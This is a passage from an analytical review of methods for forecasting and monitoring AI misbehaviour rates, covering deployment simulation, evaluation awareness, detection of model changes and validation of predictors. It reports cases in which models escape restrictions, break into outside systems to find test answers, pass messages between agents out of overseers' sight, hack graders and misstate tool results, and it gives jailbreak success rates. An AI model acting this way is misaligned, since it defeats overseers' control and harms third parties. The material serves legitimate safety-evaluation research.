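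### Right about direction, no better than no change

Nine categories of disallowed content had results from both the simulation and the challenging prompts. Across the three releases that the researchers forecast, the rate for a category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of 27 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these 13 changes (92 per cent), and the challenging prompts predicted 7 (54 per cent). Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the prompts in 16.

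Part of this gap comes from the extremism category, where no model gave an unsafe reply to the challenging prompts. Those prompts therefore always predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong all three times. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7. The forecasts for earlier releases were retrospective, and only those for GPT-5.4 were blind to the outcome. GPT-5.4 accounts for just four of the 13 large changes. The simulation predicted all four, and the prompts predicted two.

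Challenging prompts are also a weak baseline for forecasting rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. The researchers converted those error rates into forecasts by fitting a two-parameter formula to only three earlier releases in each category.

The no-change baseline was much harder to beat. The table gives some of the simulation's best and worst results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

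| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
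| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that false claims about tools would triple, which the no-change baseline missed. But it underestimated calculator hacking 21-fold, predicting 17 cases per million conversations when the actual rate was 352. It predicted a sixfold fall from GPT-5.2's real rate, but calculator hacking became three times as common.

The simulation scored better than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the results did not support the first hypothesis. Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, selecting those categories guarantees that the baseline is wrong by at least that factor in each. In the other nine categories, the baseline was off by less than that,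 and the simulation beat it in only three. An evaluator cannot know before release which group a category will fall into, so the fair comparison is across all 20.

Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some behaviours are always far more common than others, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change baseline. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts, with the largest errors roughly ten times bigger. The no-change baseline also had a median error of about a factor of 1.5 for GPT-5.4.

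### Forecasts that changed after release

The researchers filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they filed new forecasts on 20 April. They had not yet seen the real rates, which they first looked at on 21 April, but the model had been in public use for weeks and they could have formed impressions of it.

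After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two errors. They had incorrectly converted the challenging-prompt results into rates, which made that competing method look worse than it was. They had also entered GPT-5.2's rate for inventing facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The table shows the p-values at each stage, where a low value favours the simulation.

| Version of the forecasts | Against no change | Against challenging prompts |
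|---|---|---|
| Filed before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised after release, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Errors corrected, outcomes seen | 0.66 | 0.047 |

These p-values come from a sign-flip test. If two methods were equally good, each category's difference in score would be as likely to favour one as the other. With nine categories there are 512 ways to assign the signs, and 24 of them give an average at least as favourable to the simulation as the observed average, so p = 24/512 = 0.047.

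The forecasts filed before release did not clearly outperform either alternative. Correcting the mistyped rate accounts for all of the later change in the first comparison, which shows how much the average depends on a single common behaviour. Correcting both errors was right, but Williams and colleagues say that the final result against challenging prompts should not count as confirmatory, even though its p-value is below 0.05. Readers can judge this only because the preregistration preserved the earlier versions.

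In the system card, dated 5 March, OpenAI also estimated that 99.9534 per cent of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves 46.6 violations per 100,000. It expected a lower rate in real use because other safeguards would also apply. The revised forecast was 36.5 and the measured rate was 63.4, so the revision made the forecast for this category less accurate.

OpenAI also concluded from the estimates that the release was unlikely to produce "very significant increases" in misbehaviour, but did not specify how large an increase would count as very significant. Calculator hacking and false claims about tools both later tripled. Because OpenAI did not set a threshold in advance, we cannot tell whether these increases contradict its conclusion.

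### Errors from the environment and from the sample

A simulation can go wrong because the new model runs in an unrealistic environment, or because the old conversations differ from the ones it will actually have. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on GPT-5.4's own conversations:

forecast / real rate = (simulated on GPT-5.2 conversations / simulated on GPT-5.4 conversations) × (simulated on GPT-5.4 conversations / real rate)

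The first ratio measures the error from the sample of conversations, and the second measures the error from the environment. These errors can partly cancel out. The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT users, which they report having since fixed.

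This calculation requires real conversations with the new model, so nobody can do it before release. But an evaluator can already simulate the current model on its own conversations and compare the simulated rates with the real ones. For harassment, the simulated rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 and the real rate was 56.0. Scaling up the GPT-5.4 forecast in the same proportion gives 54, which is much closer to the real rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. Across the nine categories of disallowed content, however, this correction would have reduced the typical error only from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.4. The idea for the correction also came from looking at the outcomes, so it needs testing on another release.

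The age of the sample may matter too. The GPT-5.2 conversations in the study ended on 31 January, almost six weeks before the GPT-5.4 window opened on 12 March. Rates varied widely within a single release, which suggests using the most recent conversations. The researchers chose a long period to cover more kinds of use and now think that recent data might have been better, but they have not tested this directly. Recent data would also improve the no-change baseline, which could use last week's rate instead of an average over the whole release. The simulation might therefore still not beat it.

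Agents are harder to simulate because their behaviour depends on files, websites and other programs. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the evaluator wants to forecast. The researchers therefore had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex. The researchers gave this second model the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

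A separate model then tried to tell real final turns from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated turn for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time without these aids and 49.5 per cent with them, where 50 per cent means that it could not tell them apart. Simulating GPT-5.4 on its own records also gave misbehaviour rates close to the real ones. These results are good evidence that the environment is realistic, but they don't test a forecast for a new model. The study includes forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent but doesn't compare them with its later behaviour.

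### Test awareness in simulated conversations

Simulated conversations have a clear advantage over traditional tests because models rarely identify them as tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as real use or evaluation. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones. The usual clues were exam-style questions or requests to produce a particular solution file.

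The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about being tested. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of samples, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. On every measure of awareness, the simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. The simulation also forecast this behaviour well for GPT-5.4, at 2.7 cases per 100,000 against a real rate of 2.2, down from 10.3 for GPT-5.2.

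Most of this evidence concerns chat and comes from simulating GPT-5.2 on its own conversations, with the same model as the classifier. In a forum discussion of the work by Williams and colleagues, one reply suggests that tool errors and unexpected file changes are among the things that make models suspect a test. Models could therefore suspect a test less often in a simulation that leaves out such errors than in real use.

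### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside evaluators cannot access private ChatGPT traffic, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to release. They had three GPT-5-series models write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They were right about which of two models would behave better 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

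*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95 per cent were within a factor of about 11 of them. For six categories related to agents' work, such as false claims about tools or finished tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they contain little of the context in which agents go wrong.

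An outside evaluator usually cannot read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for the misalignment categories from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, and forecasts of concealed uncertainty worsened most. In the smaller comparison by Williams and colleagues, the error rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies. For the 11 models also tested with Petri, Anthropic's automated alignment test, the two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). But they had no real traffic from the other companies, so this shows only that the two tests rank models similarly. They suggest that both may mainly reflect common faults, such as making things up, instead of the rarer and more serious behaviour that Petri is designed to provoke.

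### Harm too rare to appear in the sample

A sample that contains no cases of a behaviour does not show that its rate is zero. The calculation that gave a minimum of 59 harmless runs for a 5 per cent false-alarm budget also applies here. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate p at which the chance of seeing no case in n independent conversations falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

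The table shows the resulting probability that samples of different sizes would miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

| Conversations without a case | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of missing a one-in-ten-million failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 99% |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,000 | 90% |
| 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 37% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 5% |

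If a failure occurs about once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations would probably contain no examples of it, but a service that handled 100 million would produce about ten. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and continues to rely on adversarial tests for rarer risks.

The 3/n bound also assumes that the judge detects every case. If it detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Having many conversations from the same few users would raise the bound further. Above all, the bound applies only to conversations like those in the sample, so finding no harmful behaviour in ordinary chat sets no upper limit on how often it will occur when the model has a new tool.

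Finding an unknown kind of misbehaviour takes more data than ruling out a known one. The third hypothesis had a threshold of 0.003 per cent, or about 1 in 35,000, even with a sample of about 700,000 conversations. The researchers counted on noticing a new kind of behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. To keep the total chance of missing any of them to 5 per cent, they needed an expected 20 cases of each, so the threshold for a sample of n conversations is about 20/n instead of 3/n.

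The search of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new kind of misbehaviour, which is consistent with the hypothesis. But the calculation assumes that the search always detects a behaviour that occurs ten times. The only evidence for this assumption is that the search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, and calculator hacking was unusually common in that model.

Sampling more heavily from risky conversations can tighten the upper limit on a rare failure's rate. Suppose a failure can occur only in conversations about one subject, which make up one in 1,000 of the total. A million simulated conversations on that subject without a failure would put an upper limit of 3 in a million on the rate within that subject, and 3 in a billion on the rate over all traffic. Williams and colleagues propose this kind of sampling as future work, with a correction for the uneven selection.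 The method depends on knowing where the failure can occur, so it is least useful for risks that nobody has foreseen.

### Harm that comes before release

A record that begins at public release leaves out everything a model does during testing and internal use. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases of serious misbehaviour by model versions that the public had never used.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model misbehaved in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. In one case, it was told to post some results only to the company's Slack. It spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its environment, then posted the results publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions.

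OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions instead of single actions. It then reran a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, and reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. This is a useful check on known failures, but it does not test whether the safeguards catch new ones. OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored limited access. It does not give the number of sessions, so outsiders cannot calculate a 3/n bound on the rate of circumvention.

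OpenAI (2026) disclosed the second case a day later. During an internal test of hacking ability, its models escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the test's answers. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, running with fewer safeguards than usual. Another, which was responsible for most of the attack, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and has since deactivated. A comparison limited to public releases would have excluded that prototype. If developers hold back the models that behave worst, such a comparison also omits some of the cases that matter most for judging a warning signal.

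According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another on 12 May. An internal team noticed such messages and forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. The people who responded to a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant these observations were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, based on OpenAI's technical account, that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

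OpenAI later examined a training run that had contributed to the prototype. It found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems and unauthorized communication between agents had both become more frequent as training went on. Either rate might have served as an early signal, but OpenAI looked for these increases after the break-in, with monitors it had improved using what it learned from the investigation. It does not report how often other training runs showed the same increases without serious harm. The six-week lead time therefore comes from one case chosen in hindsight, with no false-alarm rate. The same limits apply to OpenAI's estimate that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in.

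The outcome record must also include the conditions the model ran under. OpenAI did not run its monitors of model reasoning on these tests, and the test setup lacked many of the safeguards applied to ChatGPT users' conversations. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production setup. A forecast could therefore have been accurate for chat but useless for predicting what the model would do in the earlier tests.

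Evaluators therefore need to start recording outcomes when staff first run a model, including during training and testing. For each setup, the record should give the model version, the tools and safeguards in place, the number of runs, and the dates when any harm began and was discovered. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all training by trial and error and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. This monitoring could supply much of the record.

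Outsiders may still not see such a record. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened. It also quotes a commentator as saying that even the Hugging Face break-in apparently would not have had to be reported under the AI safety laws of California, New York or Illinois.

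## Systems that change after they are measured

A record of a system's later behaviour shows whether a predictor worked for that system, but the product people use next month may be a different system under the same name.

### What can change under one name

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes changes to the model from changes to the system around it, such as its safety filters. It also lists differences between the places where people use the model, such as a chatbot and an API (which lets other software send requests to the model).

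A provider can change a model's weights without changing its name. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over 19 months. A provider can also run the same weights more cheaply, for example by storing them at lower precision. Some models consist of many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and *SafeStart* (2026) examines how much less safe these models become when they use fewer experts for each token.

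A provider can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok ran on the platform X with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. The reasoning setting can matter just as much, since Kaplan found a 30-point shift that barely showed until reasoning was turned off. A new tool gives an agent new ways to do harm. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) suspect in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that memory of earlier conversations makes a chatbot more likely to reinforce a user's delusions, but they could not test this because their method excluded memory.

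A system's rate of harmful behaviour can also change because its users change. Kirgis and colleagues had a second model play a trusting user in conversations with GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, outweighed helpful behaviour in all five conversations about conspiracy theories. Helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour in three of the five conversations about mania or psychosis. If more users began to discuss conspiracy theories, GPT-4o's overall rate of harmful behaviour would probably rise even if the software stayed the same.

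### Three ways a change breaks a predictor

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent for different customers, and 100 of them turn harmful each month. An early test has a detection rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, so it flags 80 of the copies that later turn harmful and 90 of the 900 that stay harmless. The table shows the results at the same alarm threshold after three different updates.

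| | Alarms | Correct alarms | Harmful copies missed | Risk without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 170 | 80 (47%) | 20 | 2.4% |
| The signal's level falls | 54 | 44 (81%) | 56 | 5.9% |
| Harm becomes more common | 310 | 240 (77%) | 60 | 8.7% |
| The signal's link with harm weakens | 170 | 25 (15%) | 75 | 9.0% |

In the second row, every copy's score falls by one standard deviation, perhaps because the new version writes shorter answers, but the copies are as dangerous as before. The test ranks the copies as well as it did, so its AUROC is unchanged, but the old threshold is now too high. The test therefore misses more than half of the harmful copies. The share of alarms that are correct rises from 47 to 81 per cent, so a company that reviewed only its alarms would think the test had improved. These figures assume normally distributed scores.

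In the third row, a new tool triples the number of harmful copies to 300. The detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, but a copy without an alarm is now 3.6 times as likely to turn harmful, so the old forecasts are much too low.

In the last row, the scores are distributed as before and harm is as common as before, but the copies with high scores are mostly no longer the ones that turn harmful. The signal alone cannot reveal this. The overall rate of harm is

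P(harm) = Σ P(signal = x) × P(harm | signal = x), summed over all values x

Monitoring the signal shows only how often each value occurs, and the risk at each value can change while those frequencies stay the same. The company would count 170 alarms and 100 harmful copies a month both before and after the update, so it would find the problem only by matching each copy's earlier score with its later behaviour. Following up 50 flagged copies would probably be enough to detect the change, since about 24 of 50 copies flagged before the update would turn harmful, compared with about 7 of 50 flagged after it.

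Kaplan describes a real case of this kind, from a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues. A model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks became misaligned in other ways too. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent. After that training, a good chat score was no longer evidence of good behaviour as an agent.

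The meaning of a score can also change between model versions. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared harm ratings across eight model releases and placed refusals in the lowest category of harm. A model could therefore score well by answering safely or by refusing to answer. The newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than their predecessors, so equal scores from an old and a new version could reflect different mixtures of safe answers and refusals.

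### Evidence from hosted models

The best-known early evidence, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered these as separate dated versions, so the study measured differences between releases, not secret changes to one of them. The researchers asked each version 100 questions that a model should not answer directly, once plainly and once with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past safety training. The jailbreak told the model to play an amoral chatbot.

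| Version | Plain questions answered | Answered with the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 21% | 78% |
| GPT-4, June | 5% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 8% | 96% |

The share of plain questions that a version answered did not reliably predict its vulnerability to jailbreaks. The March version of GPT-3.5 answered the fewest plain questions, but the jailbreak worked on it every time. The two June versions answered similar shares of the plain questions (5 and 8 per cent), but their jailbreak rates were 31 and 96 per cent. Both of GPT-4's rates fell, so anyone who had studied only GPT-4 might have concluded that plain questions do predict vulnerability.

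Programming ability is not a measure of harm, but it shows even more clearly how the meaning of a measurement can change. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests as delivered fell from 52 per cent in March to 10 per cent in June. Much of the fall occurred because the June version added formatting marks around its code. When the researchers removed these marks, the share rose from 52 per cent in March to 70 per cent in June. An evaluator who relied on the first measure would have concluded that the model had become much worse at programming.

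Averages can also stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points between versions, but 27.9 per cent of its answers changed. Some of this was probably random variation. On an opinion survey, 27 per cent of GPT-3.5's answers changed between versions, compared with 2.8 and 7.0 per cent when Chen and colleagues ran the same version twice.

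In more recent work, Kirgis and colleagues ran 14 conversations of 20 turns with GPT-5 in early October 2025. They used an API name that, according to OpenAI, points to whichever version ChatGPT is using, so the model behind it can change. They compared the results with those from mid-August on the same 14 opening prompts, which came from SpiralBench, a benchmark created by one of their co-authors. GPT-5 graded both sets. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as intense as helpful behaviour, but by October helpful behaviour was much more intense than harmful behaviour.

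A difference in how the two teams ran the test could have contributed, but this is less likely because GPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates. The size of the October lead is less certain. Kirgis and colleagues describe it as similar to the August gap, but in their human graders' averages, helpful behaviour was only about 2.6 times as high as harmful behaviour. Behaviour improved, but a forecast for October based on the August results would have been badly wrong.

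A fault can also affect only some of the requests sent to a model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At their worst, the bugs affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the questions in a test conducted at that time would have gone to servers that were working properly.

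### Detecting changes from outside

Running a full benchmark often enough to catch such changes is expensive. DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The 2025 study by Chauvin and colleagues instead sends a model the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, that is, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compare averages from two sets of replies:

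S = (1/n) × Σ | a₁(i) − a₂(i) |

Here a₁(i) and a₂(i) are the average log probabilities of token i in the two sets, and n is the number of different tokens that appear. If three tokens have averages of −0.5, −2.0 and −3.0 in the first set and −0.6, −1.4 and −3.8 in the second, S is (0.1 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.5. To test whether chance could explain a value this large, the researchers shuffle all the replies into two random groups many times and count how often S is at least as high.

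In tests on 290 altered copies of five small open models, the method had an AUROC of 0.92 for telling altered from original models, compared with 0.88 for a test of 100 algebra questions and 0.67 for a comparison of longer replies. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14, against $332 and $146 for the alternatives. The method could detect a single step of training on the whole network, but training a small add-on was much harder to detect. In one model, at the same very low learning rate, 256 steps of add-on training moved the weights about as far as one step of whole-network training. The difficulty of detecting add-on training is a significant weakness for detecting emergent misalignment, which researchers often produce by training such add-ons.

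The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. For each endpoint, they repeatedly compared two adjacent sets of 24 replies. They recorded a suspected change when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the average of its last 100 values. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7.

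This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation. The rate was 2.2 at Fireworks and zero at OpenAI. All but three of the changes affected models with publicly available weights, which users might expect to be the most stable.

Nobody outside the providers knows which of these alarms were correct. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one said it made changes regularly. Without a record of the real changes, nobody can calculate the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. The strict rule probably produced few false alarms from random variation, but it could miss small changes. It could also miss gradual ones, because each comparison covered only about two days.

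A real change may also have no effect on behaviour. In one case the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, and the researchers think the provider had only changed how it converted tokens to text. An alarm is therefore a reason to rerun the safety tests, but it cannot show whether the model has become more harmful. The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence about a predictor, since new tools, new users or a new kind of conversation may leave the response to "x" unchanged.

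Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. Their method for detecting changes to a model needs only its replies. It uses prompts for which the two most likely tokens have almost equal probability, so even a small change to the model can alter which one appears. They demonstrated the method on 131 endpoints and put its cost at a thirtieth of that of existing methods with the same access.

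### What providers disclose

If providers announced changes, an evaluator would not need to infer them from token probabilities. Abraham and Bucknall checked the public documents and APIs of nine model developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and of seven companies that host other developers' models.

| What the developer provides | Developers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 |
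| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| A list of which version each general name currently points to | 2 |
| Release notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 |
| The exact version used in the safety evaluation | 1 |
| A way to confirm that a response came from the evaluated version | 0 |

Anthropic was the only developer that named the evaluated version, and it did so only in part. Some of its results on dangerous capabilities were the highest scores from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. None of the seven developers that also ran a chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using. Six of the nine developers had terms of service that prohibited independent benchmarking or could be read that way.

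These figures measure disclosure, not how often undisclosed changes occur. One person did the scoring, although a co-author later checked the evidence behind it. Still, the gap in disclosure matters to anyone reusing a published validation, because an outsider cannot confirm that the system in use is the one the developer validated.

Better records are technically possible. Replicate, one of the hosting companies, identifies each model by a code computed from its contents and keeps older versions available. An evaluator who saves the code can later check whether the model is identical to the one they tested.

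### Deciding whether old evidence still applies

Evaluators should first record what they tested. The record should include the dated model name, the company hosting it, the time of the test, the system prompt, the reasoning setting and its token limit, the sampling settings, the tools and permissions, the contents of any memory, the safety filters, the version of the judge, and a description of the users or prompts. An outsider who cannot see the system prompt or filters can save a set of log probabilities or replies as a fingerprint and compare later versions with it.

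After a change, the evaluator should run the old and new versions on the same fixed set of questions, and then on a fresh set. The fresh questions could not have influenced the update, even through deliberate optimisation against the test, so they show whether the result extends beyond the fixed set. Both versions have to answer the fresh questions, because otherwise a harder set could make the new version look worse than the old one.

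If the old version is no longer available from its developer, the evaluator can regrade its stored answers with the current judge. Another host may also still offer the old version. For example, Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic retired it from its own API. But the host's own filters and settings could affect the result.

Evaluators should also run the old version more than once, to show how much the results vary without an update. *SafeStart* used 472 harmful requests and had each model always choose its most probable token, which removes the deliberate randomness. When the researchers reran the original models with the requests in a different order, the share of harmful responses still moved by up to 2.75 percentage points across 84 comparisons, so a 2-point difference after an update would be within that range.

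Evaluators can provisionally keep using the old validation if the differences on both question sets are within a margin fixed beforehand and nothing has changed that could plausibly alter how harm arises. The second condition is not met if the system is given a new tool, a different reasoning setting, or further safety training on questions similar to the test, even if every score is identical. Evaluators should then treat the predictor as unvalidated until new outcomes are available, and should not use a low forecast as a reason to skip a full behavioural test.

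### Adjusting or refitting the predictor

New outcomes may show that the old forecasts need only a correction. If p is the old forecast and q the corrected one, the usual formula is

log( q / (1 − q) ) = a + b × log( p / (1 − p) )

When the old forecasts are still right, a is 0 and b is 1. The evaluator can estimate a alone, estimate both, or discard the old formula and fit a new one.

| Adjustment | When it is enough | New outcome data it needs |
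|---|---|---|
| Intercept (a) | The odds are wrong by the same factor at every forecast | The number of harmful cases in a representative sample with known forecasts |
| Intercept and slope (a and b) | The ranking holds, but the forecasts are too extreme or too cautious | Harmful and harmless cases at both low and high forecasts |
| Full refit | The ranking has changed, or the predictor needs other signals | Complete signal histories with outcomes, and further unseen cases for testing |

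Adjusting the intercept multiplies the odds of harm by the same factor for every system. In the example of 1,000 copies, harm rose from 10 to 30 per cent, so the odds rose from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of 3.86. Applying this factor raises the forecast from 47 to 77 per cent for flagged copies and from 2.4 to 8.7 per cent for the others, which are the correct figures after the update.

The precision of this correction depends mainly on the number of harmful cases. If 60 of 200 copies turn harmful, the evaluator can estimate the overall odds to within a factor of about 1.35. If only 2 do, the estimate is only accurate to within a factor of about 4.

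Adjusting the intercept also corrects a uniform shift in the signal. The evaluator can measure the shift without outcome data by running both versions on the same questions. But lower scores could mean that the new version really is safer, and only its later behaviour can show whether it is.

Suppose that 100 systems had a forecast of 5 per cent and 100 had a forecast of 80 per cent, and that 15 of the first group and 60 of the second turn harmful after an update. The old forecasts were too extreme at both ends, so the slope needs adjusting. The best fit has a slope of b = 0.49 and an intercept of a = −0.28, which would change a forecast of 50 per cent to 43 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for b runs from 0.34 to 0.65, so these 200 outcomes are enough to show that the slope has changed. If the evaluator had followed up only the systems with high forecasts, they could not have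 distinguished a change in slope from a change in intercept.

Neither adjustment improves the ranking. In the example where the signal's link with harm weakened, recalibration would give forecasts of 15 per cent for flagged copies and 9 per cent for the rest, which are accurate on average but of little use for deciding which copies to stop. The evaluator then has to refit the predictor or find a better signal. Refitting can help considerably, as it did when the trait-space monitor failed on the larger Qwen model.

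A refit estimates more quantities than a recalibration, so with few new outcomes it is more likely to fit chance patterns. The evaluator should compare the adjustments on unseen cases from the new version and use the simplest one that does about as well as the best. The evaluator then needs to set the alarm threshold again.

If the forecast horizon is 30 days, the first complete outcomes are available only 30 days after the first new measurements, and the system may be updated again before then.

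### Testing on a schedule or after each change

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose that companies building on hosted models test each update before adopting it. The company first writes down what the model must do, with measurable limits. It then groups its tests by type of risk, runs each test several times, and compares each group's results with that group's limit, so that an improvement in one group can't hide a failure in another. If any group fails, a "compatibility gate" blocks the update until someone reviews it. In their example of a programming assistant, the limits are a pass rate above 95 per cent for database code, correct formatting in every output, and no security violations.

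The evidence for the proposal is preliminary. Chishti and colleagues tried 25 programming prompts on seven Claude models, with three to five runs of each, and chose the limits by intuition. They found failures in specific groups, mostly in structured output, but these were ordinary software faults, not harmful behaviour. One function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed its tests one day and failed a test of safe encoding the next. They suggest an undisclosed infrastructure change, but with so few runs the difference could easily have been random variation.

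Five runs are also too few for a gate that concerns serious harm. Five runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 45 per cent. A gate that required five passes would also often block an acceptable update, because a model that passes 95 per cent of the time will fail at least one of five runs 23 per cent of the time.

A gate should compare each update with the version on which the predictor was validated, as well as with the previous version. If it compared updates only with the previous version and allowed a fall of up to 2 points each time, five updates that each lowered the score by 1.5 points would all pass, despite a total fall of 7.5 points.

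Testing after each change works best for developers, who know when changes occur. Outsiders will miss changes that the provider does not announce, and neither group will notice a gradual change in users this way. Scheduled tests can catch both unannounced changes and gradual changes in users, but later. With a test every 30 days, a change goes unnoticed for 15 days on average. Chauvin and colleagues found an average of 0.86 changes per endpoint a year. If changes happened at random at that rate, about 19 per cent of endpoints would have changed within three months and 58 per cent within a year. An annual test would therefore be too infrequent for a typical endpoint in their sample, though the rates varied greatly between providers.

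*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) notes that repeated tests of specific abilities are usually too expensive to cover many models and providers. An evaluator can instead run a quick check for changes every hour or day, and a full test whenever the check raises an alarm or the provider announces an update. Because the quick check cannot detect every change, the validation can also have a fixed expiry date, after which nobody may rely on it without new outcomes.

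Abraham and Bucknall also propose a full re-evaluation after a large shift in capabilities or refusals, updated documentation after a smaller drift in behaviour, and only disclosure after a change to a component such as the system prompt or tools. Disclosure is not enough for a predictor of harm, so a new tool or a different reasoning setting should also trigger new tests and another check of outcomes.

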